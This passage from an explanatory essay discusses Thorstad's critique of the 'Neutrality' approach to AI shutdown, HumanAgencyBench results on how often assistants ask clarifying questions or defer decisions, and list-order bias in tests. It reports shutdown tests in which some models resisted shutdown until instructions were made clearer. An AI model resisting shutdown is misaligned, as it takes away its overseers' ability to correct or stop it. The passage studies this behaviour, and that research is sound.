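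Thorstad compares the loss to a tax on performance, which is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise be likely to resist shutdown when it matters. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad reviews, clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance, though one model needed much more emphatic wording than the others. Thorstad takes this as a reason to doubt that the loss is necessary. But an instruction works only if the model is disposed to follow it, and Neutrality is meant for agents whose goals have gone wrong.

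### How often assistants ask and defer

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI assistants ask questions and leave decisions to the user. It tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated messages for each. Another model graded each reply out of 10, taking off points for specific faults, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages.

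In the test of clarifying questions, every message leaves out something important. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Asking therefore became much more common within a couple of years, and even the newest models tested are now old.

A model's habit of asking can be fragile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far above other models of its time, but almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit for the reply, lowered its score. A client can't count on a model to ask if an instruction about length can stop it from asking.

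In one test, Sturgeon and colleagues looked at how models respond when a user asks them to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models scored higher if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%, with large differences between developers.

| Developer | Average score for deferring important decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
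| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Scores also varied widely between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.8%, and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

Asking and deferring seem to be separate habits. Grok 4 was among the models that asked the most questions, but models from its developer, xAI, deferred the least on average. An assistant may therefore ask the client about the server's traffic and still choose the setting itself.

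A high score isn't always good. In the second test, the user has asked the model to decide and given reasons, such as stress, so a model that decides is following instructions. When the decision is about a server setting, the client usually wants the model to decide. The first test doesn't include messages that are already clear, so it can't detect a model that asks too many questions. Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may prefer a good guess to a question, and advise against treating the scores as a target.

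The grading is also partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, the grading model agreed moderately well with their average grades, and better than individual people agreed with the average of the others.

### When the order of the list decides

None of these tests directly measures what a model does when it has no reason to prefer one option. The best evidence comes from studies of list order. Buecheler and colleagues, for example, found a bias towards the first of two matched products.

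Such a bias can distort tests for Neutrality. A model that favours the first option would look safe if "leave the shutdown time alone" always came first, and dangerous if it always came last. Researchers can separate this bias from the model's preference by repeating each question with the options in a different order. The server's client can use the same check. If the assistant recommends A when the prompt lists A first and B when it lists B first, the recommendation contains no information about the traffic.

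Reordering a list of options doesn't show what a model would do without the list. Sturgeon and colleagues first tried a multiple-choice format, but switched to grading full replies after finding that the models' selections didn't match what they did when answering freely. A server assistant usually writes its own commands instead of choosing from labelled options, and it may settle on a setting without listing the alternatives.
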